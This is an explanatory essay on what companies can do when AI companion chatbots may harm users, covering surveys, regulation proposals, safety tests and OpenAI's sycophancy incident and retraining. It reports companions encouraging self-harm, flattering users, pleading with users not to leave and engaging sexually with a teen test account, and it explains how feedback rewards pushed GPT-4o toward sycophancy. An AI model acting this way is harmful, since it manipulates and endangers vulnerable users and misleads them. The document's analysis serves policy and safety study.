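# Whether an AI system should keep operating when there is evidence that it causes harm

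## AI companions and what a company can do about a harmful one

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies sometimes learn, for example from a parent's complaint or a family's lawsuit, that a companion they run may be hurting people, while many other users say it helps them. The company has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the harm outweighs the help, and people keep using the product while the company waits.

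People report both benefits and harms from AI companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 77% often or sometimes feel better after an exchange with AI, and 16% often or sometimes feel worse. Some said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much (35%) or makes them feel less in touch with reality (15%). The general public is more pessimistic. In a June 2026 Pew poll, summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of US adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help. These are opinions and self-reports, so they can't establish how the products actually affect people.

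The decision falls to the deployer, the company that offers the system to users and can change or stop it. California law has a similar term, "operator", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to people in California. Often the deployer also trained the model. The company behind a small companion app may rent its model from another company, and it can then rewrite the model's instructions but probably can't retrain it.

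### What counts as a companion

The clearest examples of AI companions are apps built for companionship, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. According to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), they differ from ordinary chatbots because their makers designed them for a continuing relationship and gave them names, personalities and memories. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes apps in which users choose a ready-made character for free or pay about $10 to $20 a month for more control over its appearance, traits and voice. Users can also write a backstory for the character. In Replika, relationship statuses such as "partner" or "spouse" cost extra.

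General assistants such as ChatGPT also belong in the category, because people use them in the same way. Among the users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. That question covered use for any purpose, so it doesn't show which tools people confide in. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* has better evidence, from a survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had mostly or wholly used tools that weren't designed for it.

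Lawmakers define AI companions in a similar way. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with several exemptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's earlier law as slightly narrower because it also refers to a chatbot's ability to keep a user's history or send unsolicited prompts. The trade publication Built In counts ChatGPT as a companion chatbot when people use it for more personal conversations.

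If an AI companion is defined by how people use it, ChatGPT is a companion to someone who confides in it every night and an office tool to someone who uses it for work. This makes a harmful companion harder for the deployer to address, because almost any change to the underlying model affects both users.

### How many people use one

Published figures run from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers, and much of that spread comes from what the pollsters asked.

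The low figure is from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Even 4% of US adults is more than ten million people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports higher use among younger adults. Among those under 30, 7% said they used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, compared with 1% and 2% of those over 65.

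The Elon survey's figure of 27% of adult internet users includes anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Some of its narrower questions are more useful. Of that 27%, 31% consider their AI a friend (about 8% of adult internet users), and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters (about 6%). These shares are much closer to Pew's numbers. The 6% is also a fair first guess at how many people would feel the loss badly if companions disappeared.

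The widely quoted figure for teenagers comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a release from the American child-safety group Common Sense Media. The group surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used a companion, according to a presentation by Robb, who co-wrote the underlying report. A survey a few months later, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots at all, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Companion use did not fall that far in a few months. The 72% includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, but Common Sense also found that about half of those surveyed were regular users, so the wording of the questions must explain most of the gap.

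Newer surveys of young people have the same trouble:

- In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 77% of US teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. It did not separate companions from other chatbots.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked something more specific. Of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of everyone that age.
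- The Jed Foundation said in July that more than one in ten of the 5,500 students it surveyed talk to AI for companionship. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), on what appears to be the same survey, puts at nearly two-thirds the share who use AI for schoolwork and also turn to it for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. The second description takes in far more than the first.
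- Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, the United States among them. A third (33%) had used AI as a companion.

On a cautious reading, about one in ten American adults, and between one in eight and one in three American minors, have talked to a chatbot about feelings or personal problems. Fewer treat it as a companion in the full sense.

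### The parts a deployer can change

When a user sends a message, the app typically combines it with the company's standing instructions, a description of the character, notes from earlier conversations and the recent exchange. The model generates a reply from this combined text, and separate software may check the reply before the user sees it. The company that runs the app can intervene at each of these points.

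The deepest change a company can make to a harmful companion is to retrain its model. The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that govern its general behavior, such as how warmly it writes and how readily it agrees. Retraining adjusts those numbers. A 2023 safety page stated that Replika's maker had trained its models further to respond more safely on the subject of self-harm. But it is hard to change one behavior without changing others. A model trained to agree less may also seem colder, and people who liked its old manner will notice.

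Instructions are plain-language text ("do not claim to be human"). A company can rewrite them in an afternoon, but models don't always follow them. Filters are separate programs that block or replace certain messages, and they work well when a dangerous topic appears in a single message. A filter would have trouble detecting that a user is drifting away from friends over six months of pleasant conversation in which no single message is objectionable.

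Memory turns a series of chats into something like a relationship. Psychiatric Times argues that memory deepens emotional dependence, in which a user finds it hard to rely less on a companion and this reliance crowds out other support. Robb similarly says that Nomi's long-term memory creates the illusion of a deepening relationship. A deployer can shorten a companion's memory, switch it off or delete it.

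A company can also remove features of a companion app without changing the model. Claire Boine, a law researcher, downloaded Replika to try it and two minutes later received a message that read "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Some apps add a random delay before a reply, and Scientific American notes that inconsistent rewards of this kind keep people hooked. Lonely users would probably lose little if a company removed such messages or delays.

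Age limits are hard to enforce. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion.

### The possible actions, from mildest to most severe

| Action | What the deployer does | What it costs | How easily the deployer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Changes nothing while evidence comes in | Any harm continues | It can act later, but cannot take back harm in the meantime |
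| Warn | Adds reminders that the companion is software, notes on risks, or details of crisis services | Little money; users may ignore the notices | At once |
| Restrict | Limits who may use the product, for how long, or for what | Revenue, and the benefit to users it shuts out | Quickly, though some users will have left |
| Modify | Changes instructions, filters, memory or features and keeps the same model | Engineering time; the companion may feel different | Quickly, except where it has deleted memories |
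| Retrain | Trains the model itself further | Time and testing, with side effects that are hard to predict | By rollback (a return to the earlier version), if it kept that version |
| Withdraw | Ends access to a product, model or character for all users | Everyone loses it, including people it helped | Possible while it keeps the model and the users' data; the relationship may not resume |

Companies often combine several of these options. Character.AI first capped use by under-18s at two hours a day and then moved to end open-ended chats for them. For a 16-year-old, this is close to a withdrawal, even though the product stayed available to adults. Psychiatric Times reports that young users filled forums with posts expressing panic and grief. Withdrawals also vary in scope. The companion app Soulmate closed completely in 2023, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model to which many users had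 become attached, but kept the rest of the product running.

The table lists the steps by how drastic they are for the company, and users may rank them differently. Someone whose companion comes back from retraining with a changed personality may feel that the company has taken it away. Even a severe step can be reversible for a company. Italy's data-protection regulator barred Replika in 2023, and the app has since resumed operating. The top row commits the company to nothing, but it is not a safe default for users, because a death or a long decline cannot be undone in the same way.

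### Harmful replies, harmed users and excess harm

People arguing about AI companions often conflate three different things, even though there can be strong evidence for one and almost none for another.

A company can identify a harmful reply as a defect from its text alone, without knowing what happened next. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and her colleagues looked at nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. One user had asked the app whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and it answered yes. Deployers can look for such replies in their logs and in tests, and they would be unwise to wait for complaints. Common Sense Media found that 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

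A harmed user is a person who is worse off because of the product, and it is difficult to show that the product was the cause. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died by suicide in 2024 after a period of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. Nobody has to infer the death or the conversations, but the chatbot's contribution to his death is an allegation, and establishing it requires working out what would have happened to him without the chatbot. Bad replies are not a reliable sign of harm, because a user can be harmed without receiving one and can ignore a terrible one.

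Excess harm is harm above what the same people would have suffered without the product:

*excess harm = harm with the product − harm to the same people without it*

Suppose a companion has a million users, and 3,000 of them have a mental-health crisis in a year. We can learn very little about the companion's effect from that count alone. If 2,800 of the same million people would have had a crisis without the companion, it added 200 on balance. If 3,300 would have, it prevented 300 on balance, even though its logs may contain conversations that made matters worse for someone.

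No one can observe that second number directly, and comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute because lonely and distressed people may be more likely to seek out AI companions. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Gallup found the same association among its companion users, but Gault reports that its researchers could not tell which was the cause. The Jed Foundation's survey linked AI use during emotional distress to worse mental health and to more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, with the same caveat. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who was not involved in that survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both that struggling children seek out AI and that it may then make things worse.

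Even a perfect measurement of excess harm would not show how many people a product harms and how many it protects. An excess of zero could mean that the product has no effect, or that it harms 500 people and protects 500 others. A deployer who knew which was true, and who was being harmed, would often have a better option than leaving the product alone or withdrawing it.

The main dispute is over what the company should do without that knowledge. Some hold that it should not offer a companion until it can prove the companion is safe. Others would keep the product running and repair it, because they think much of the harm comes from faults that better training, filters and design can remove. Defenders of user choice hold that adults who know the risks should decide for themselves whether a companion is worth having. A fourth view is that the company should decide but be liable in court for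 the harm it causes, which works only if the company has the money to pay.

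## The case for requiring proof of safety

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe and works. The maker of an AI companion can launch first and find out about harm afterwards, and the companion stays on the market until someone shows that it hurts people. Some critics want to reverse this burden of proof, so that the company would have to show that a companion is safe before putting it on the market. If the evidence were inconclusive, the companion would stay off the market.

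This precautionary argument works even if nobody knows whether AI companions do more harm than good. Some possible harms, such as a suicide, can't be undone, whereas a company that launches a year late loses a year's revenue. Evidence is also slow to arrive. If companions weaken children's social skills, the effect could take a decade to show, and by then users will depend on their companions and companies will depend on the income. Since the company holds the chat logs and earns the money, it is the obvious party to pay for finding out whether its product is safe.

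The argument is weakest where it assumes that waiting does users little harm. If a companion talks some people out of suicide, withholding it could also cause irreversible harm. *Synthetic companions, real risks* (Gill, 2025) compares companions to painkillers, which bring relief and can create dependence, and observes that the young people who might gain most also seem to be most at risk of harm. Gill wants companies to prove that companions support vulnerable young users' development before the products spread further, but opposes age bans because they would block help that some of those users need.

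### Three layers of harm

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) turns the precautionary argument into a plan for regulation. She begins with three layers of harm.

The first is a lack of guardrails, the protections that should stop a bot from encouraging self-harm, feeding delusions or engaging in sexual role-play with a child. Bernstein calls these harms documented, although several of her sources are allegations made in lawsuits.

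The second layer is addictive design. A company that earns more when people chat longer has a reason to make leaving difficult. Bernstein names two techniques that social media lacked. One is anthropomorphism, giving the bot a human voice, a life story and apparent needs. She quotes a companion bot that told a user who was trying to leave, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The other is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

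The third layer is the loss of social skills. Children learn to deal with other people through disagreement, embarrassment and conflict, and a companion that is always available and reassuring gives them no practice. Adults might lose skills they already have. Bernstein expects this to increase loneliness, which by one well-known estimate is as bad for health as smoking fifteen cigarettes a day.

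The evidence for these layers is uneven. Transcripts show guardrails failing, but the third layer is still mostly a prediction. The cigarette figure measures the harm from loneliness, not whether companions cause it, which is the point in dispute. Bernstein also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT.

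She separates the layers because most laws deal only with the first. Crisis protocols address missing guardrails, and reminders that the bot isn't human address a little of the second layer. She thinks the third can be addressed only by keeping children away from companions altogether or, more slowly, by giving companies a legal duty to be loyal to their users.

### Approval, reporting and recall

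US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny by marketing its chatbot as a friend instead of a therapist. In a 2023 interview cited in Claypool's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer said that a chatbot doctor would be slow to launch because it must not give false information, but that friends are something "you can do really fast." Bernstein would regulate a product by its effect on health, whatever its maker intended.

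Under her plan a new companion would need pre-market approval, so its maker could not offer it until a regulator had accepted the evidence of safety. The maker would have to show that the companion:

- operates within guardrails
- does not foster excessive use
- does not displace human relationships.

Approval alone would not be enough, because companies keep changing their models and business plans. Bernstein therefore also proposes post-market surveillance, the collection and study of reports of harm after a product is in use. Companies would have to report adverse effects and changes in behavior, such as how many hours people spend with a companion. She answers complaints about paperwork by arguing that companies already gather this data for advertising and training. She leaves open exactly what they would report and whether schools that supply AI tutors should report too.

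Bernstein considers recall, the removal or correction of an unsafe product already on sale, the most urgent tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and she argues that companies cooperate because a regulator could force them to. No US agency has that power over AI companions. She would give it to the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

Software should be easier to recall than hardware. Carmakers fix some defects by sending an update to every affected vehicle while the road-safety regulator monitors the work. The maker of an AI companion could disable a harmful feature in the same way, and the product could return once the maker had redesigned it. Bernstein notes that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually get approval.

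Building all this would take years, so Bernstein suggests bills that lawmakers could pass now, such as the federal GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion bots. She says these bills, which most people call bans, are in substance recalls, because they take one unsafe kind of bot away from children, leave travel and customer-service bots alone, and let a redesigned product return. She excludes laws that let parents consent, since some children would keep their access.

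The new label fits only partly. In an ordinary recall, a product has a specific defect, and the maker can sell it again after fixing that defect. These bills treat the simulated relationship itself as the defect. A company could still offer a 16-year-old a homework helper, but it couldn't offer a companion, whatever evidence of safety it had. That may be the right policy for children, but it doesn't give companies the chance to prove safety that the rest of Bernstein's plan does.

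### Whether a company can be safer alone

Bernstein argues that a company that voluntarily made its AI companion less flattering and less clingy would lose users to a rival that kept the flattery. A rule that binds every competitor would remove that disadvantage. She says car manufacturers, similarly, did not make cars safer until the law required it.

There is decent evidence for the pressure she describes. According to Claypool, Google's leaders declined to release a chatbot Shazeer and a colleague were building because it fell short of the company's safety standards. The two left to found Character.AI, and Google later made a $2.7 billion deal to rehire them and license Character.AI's technology. Replika brought back erotic role-play for some users after a backlash, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers after protests.

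*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that opposes most such rules, cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. This finding supports Bernstein's point that a company that gives up flattery should expect to lose users, although ITIF takes it as a reason for policymakers to leave sycophancy alone.

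Her claim that no company can act alone is still too strong. Character.AI gave up open-ended chats with under-18s before any law required all its rivals to do the same. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) describes that decision as a response to California's new companion law, and families had already sued the company. Companies apparently do move first when they expect courts or lawmakers to penalize delay. This supports some form of outside pressure, of which approval before sale is only one.

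### Common Sense Media's tests

The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced the results and concluded that no one under 18 should use these companions.

Testers posed as teenagers and looked for behavior that researchers had already catalogued in relationships between people and AI, including sexual misconduct, manipulation, aggression and encouragement of self-harm. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, companions refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts. In voice mode, however, some testers had conversations that seemed to have no teen guardrails, and one companion was willing to engage in sexual behavior with an account modeled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated the age explicitly.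 Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* describes companions that supported testers who talked of dropping out of school, and others that discouraged testers from listening to worried friends.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that it was "all too easy" to get around the guardrails (*Safety group to legislators*), although developers sometimes reply that testers have to work hard to get such results.

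The group acknowledges that a companion can give a teenager somewhere to talk without judgment, offer sensible advice about friendship and encourage creative writing. It still argues for excluding minors because "You can't separate the good from the bad": the companion that helps with a poem will also discuss almost any other subject the user raises. If better engineering could separate the benefits from the harms, much of this argument would no longer hold.

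Common Sense Media's ratings also assess harm without weighing it against benefit. In its current method, described in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers often repeat a prompt several times and rate each harm by severity and likelihood. A severe harm is enough for an "unacceptable" rating even if it happens infrequently, however well the product does elsewhere. This suits a group that advises parents, who can choose something else for their child. A regulator deciding for everyone would also have to consider the teenagers who would lose help.

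Tests like these can find harmful replies but can't measure how many users are harmed. The group's own survey had mixed findings on how teenagers fare. A third of teenage users had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

A rule for companion apps might also miss much of the problem. In a later assessment, Common Sense Media (2025) found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental-health support, even though they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. Exempting general assistants from the proof requirement would let teenagers keep confiding in products that never had to be proven safe, but including them would also apply the requirement to tools used for homework.

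### Public Citizen's case

Claypool, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, is less concerned with faulty replies than with the kind of product companies are selling. Claypool argues that trouble in close relationships often comes before a mental-health crisis, so a product that stands in for such a relationship carries the same risk, and it can never return the user's affection. Claypool cites a 2016 study of about 400 people, in which suicidal thoughts were most common among those in unhappy relationships, even compared with single people. The study was about human partners, so applying its findings to software is a guess.

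Claypool accepts that some users may benefit and that companies might one day build a responsible AI companion. But the report calls the current business a "reckless experiment" and likens it to the patent medicine boom of the 1880s. It proposes putting companions in a high-risk legal category and forbidding their makers to claim health benefits.

Public Citizen's model state law would keep companion chatbots, and human-like features in other chatbots, away from minors. It makes an exception for a therapy chatbot if a licensed professional prescribes and monitors it and its developer has independent, peer-reviewed trial data showing it is safe and effective. That exception is closer to a proof-of-safety rule than the bills Bernstein supports, because a company can use evidence to qualify for it. Public Citizen also advises lawmakers to let companies phase out existing users' access gradually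 while admitting no new users, because sudden changes have set off crises in dependent users.

### Objections and Bernstein's replies

Approval would be slow. In an earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), Bernstein put the usual time to market at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. Companies replace their models far more often, so a companion could be obsolete before anyone was allowed to use it. Her answer is to start with recalls and build the approval system later. This protects children sooner, but it does nothing for people who would have been better off with a companion in the meantime. ITIF notes that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that a companion is available at any hour. Bernstein can fairly reply that availability doesn't make a product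 helpful, but the objection still holds for any users it does help.

A second difficulty is defining a safe conversation. ITIF argues that "harm" and "sycophancy" are too vague to enforce, since what one person considers polite, another may consider flattery. This objection is overstated for guardrails, because a regulator could adopt a threshold similar to Common Sense Media's, which requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. The regulator would still have to decide how many missed disclosures to tolerate. OpenAI estimates, in a figure quoted by Claypool, that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week may be expressing suicidal thoughts. Missing 5% of them would mean missing 60,000 people a week.

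Bernstein's other two requirements are harder to meet. Regulators could measure hours of use, but they would have to decide when use becomes excessive. A company would need to follow many users for years to show that a companion does not displace human relationships, and it can't do that before launch. Bernstein suggests testing recalled products on a limited basis before they return. Such trials could reveal dependence or loneliness over some months, but they couldn't show what happens to a 13-year-old's friendships by age 20. She writes that the full consequences "may not be visible for years." Requiring this proof for children therefore amounts to a long prohibition. Some supporters would accept that, but they should then make the case for a prohibition.

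ITIF also disputes the evidence. It rejects comparisons with tobacco because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. This is a good argument against treating all companions alike, but a weak one against approval, which would judge each companion separately. Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the precautionary view either, because that view is a rule for deciding under uncertainty. But supporters still have to say how much suspicion should trigger the rule. Bernstein's test of effect on health has no obvious limit and could also cover video games and social media, since she cites research on both. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, favors the less drastic approach of passing transparency rules that would build the evidence and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

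There is also a dispute over free speech, which only courts can settle. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed a California companion bill that Common Sense Media backed, saying it "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny." Bernstein replies that her plan targets design features, such as simulated neediness, and not opinions. That is plausible for a notification that says the companion misses you, but less convincing for sycophancy, which consists of what the bot says.

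The last objection is that users will go elsewhere. Minors can lie about their age, and a foreign company can ignore American law. Bernstein would make age verification compulsory, have Apple and Google remove non-compliant apps from their American stores, and pressure payment processors, as the United States has done with online gambling. She doesn't expect perfect compliance and says the aim is to change incentives for most companies. This could work well against the hundreds of small companion apps that depend on those stores, but it would do little about a free website or a model that someone runs on their own computer.

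In the Brookings webinar transcript *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), Bernstein said that parents can't keep track because users who notice guardrails on one platform "move on to the next one." The same habit would weaken a recall. The users with the strongest attachments would probably be the first to look for a replacement, perhaps on a site with no crisis protocol.

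## The case for repairing the product

If recalling an AI companion would lead its users to move to a worse one, the maker may protect them better by keeping the product running and fixing it. Most developers act on this view. They respond to evidence of harm much as they would to a bug report, by looking for the cause, changing the system and measuring it again, and they seldom consider ending the product.

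Companies have some reason to repair an AI system rather than shut it down, because software is quick to change and much of the bad behavior seems to come from particular choices in training. If so, a company can remove that behavior and keep whatever helps users, most of whom the product may never have harmed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step routine for such repairs. The company defines the harm, measures it, has outside experts check the definitions, retrains the model or changes the product, and then measures again. The routine has no step for concluding that a repair has failed.

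### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals track whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others track whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, so adding a new signal reduces the influence of the rest.

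The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, which is useful to know. But people also press thumbs-up because a reply pleased them, and agreement is pleasing. A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can tip the balance. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, then:

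*total score = (1 − w) × older signals + w × thumbs*

At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. At 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply scores 0.72. Once the weight passes one third, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody has told it to flatter anyone.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels at the time, so the rating can't reflect whether they regretted the advice a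 month later.

OpenAI's review before launch missed the problem. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide.

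Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that this one felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results from automated tests and A/B tests, and launched the model. It later described the launch as "the wrong call." The software developer Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was putting those results ahead of the testers' judgment.

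OpenAI repaired the model quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat personality flaws and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

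This is good evidence that a company can reverse a bad update, but the circumstances were favorable. The fault became obvious within a weekend, and OpenAI still had the old version. An AI companion that slowly crowds out a user's friends would not cause the same alarm, and there might be no better version to go back to.

Even in this case, the earlier version of GPT-4o was a poor standard of safety. OpenAI had been discussing the model's risk of sycophancy for some time, and clinicians later judged that a newer model gave far fewer bad replies in sensitive conversations. The rollback undid the harmful update but did not fix the older problem.

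### The October 2025 retraining

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the new model gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. On October 3, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 retrained to notice distress, avoid endorsing delusions and encourage users to spend time with other people. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

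It published three kinds of measurement:

| Type of conversation | Fall in failing replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Pass rate on OpenAI's automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
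| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved for every type of conversation. The side effects OpenAI measured were small. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. The tests did not measure whether the model seemed colder.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Clinicians saw a drop of only 39%, even though their baseline was an older model. They rated different conversations, so the two figures need not match, but there are reasons to trust the clinicians' figure more.

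OpenAI built its new automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults are gone, but an old model is bound to do poorly on a test made from its own failures, and the test will miss any new kinds of failure in its successor. OpenAI also uses the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a 97% pass rate on emotional reliance means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply. Clinicians judging whether a reply was acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

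Another weak point is that AI models grade the automated tests. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of counseling questions with 100 mental-health professionals and found that automated graders often missed safety problems the professionals had caught. If OpenAI's graders miss the same kinds of problems, its pass rates are too high.

These figures count bad replies, not harmed users. Even with better replies, people may stay just as dependent on the system if they return because it is patient and available at 3 a.m.

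### Routing, age prediction and a version for teenagers

A company can try to change the product only for users at risk instead of retraining the model for everyone. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations to a different model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), chats showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, which works through a problem before it answers.

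Routing works only if software detects the distress, which is difficult because crises are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. This is tolerable for routing, since a false alarm only means that another model answers. It would be much worse if each flag sent a message to someone's parents. It is also hard to tell how much routing helped, because OpenAI's 65% improvement on suicide and self-harm covers the retrained model and the additional safeguards together.

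Age prediction sorts users instead of conversations. OpenAI began introducing it on January 20, 2026, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). OpenAI says a model estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. This should catch some children who lie about their age, which a sign-up form can't do.

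It also misclassifies some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, who may have to show an official ID or record a selfie video to leave it. On a later help page, OpenAI warns that predictions can change, so an adult who has long used the ordinary version may suddenly be moved to the restricted one.

Since August 18, 2026, the restricted version has been a product called ChatGPT for Teens. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists the changes. The chatbot is stricter about self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, and it is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Parents with linked accounts could already receive alerts in some high-risk situations, and can now get them about eating disorders too. Elgan calls the launch an admission that OpenAI can switch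 harmful features off and chooses to leave them on for adults. That complaint is fair when a chatbot hints that it loves its user, but weaker for sexual content, which many adults want and can reasonably choose.

The launch also led to an unusual outside test of the same product before and after a repair. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some were worse in the new teen mode than before it. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was fixed.

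The parental alerts did especially badly. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who works with the institute, describes conversations of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour that triggered none.

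The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for tighter rules, and a dozen or so staged accounts can't show how often alerts fail for real families. OpenAI may have set a high threshold to avoid thousands of false alarms, or its system may need more history than a new account provides. Neither explanation would help a parent who set up an account last week and trusts the alerts. A safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because parents who rely on it may stop checking.

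OpenAI could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing how many alerts it sends and how many cases it later finds it missed. It has made a start by releasing its first report on teen use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

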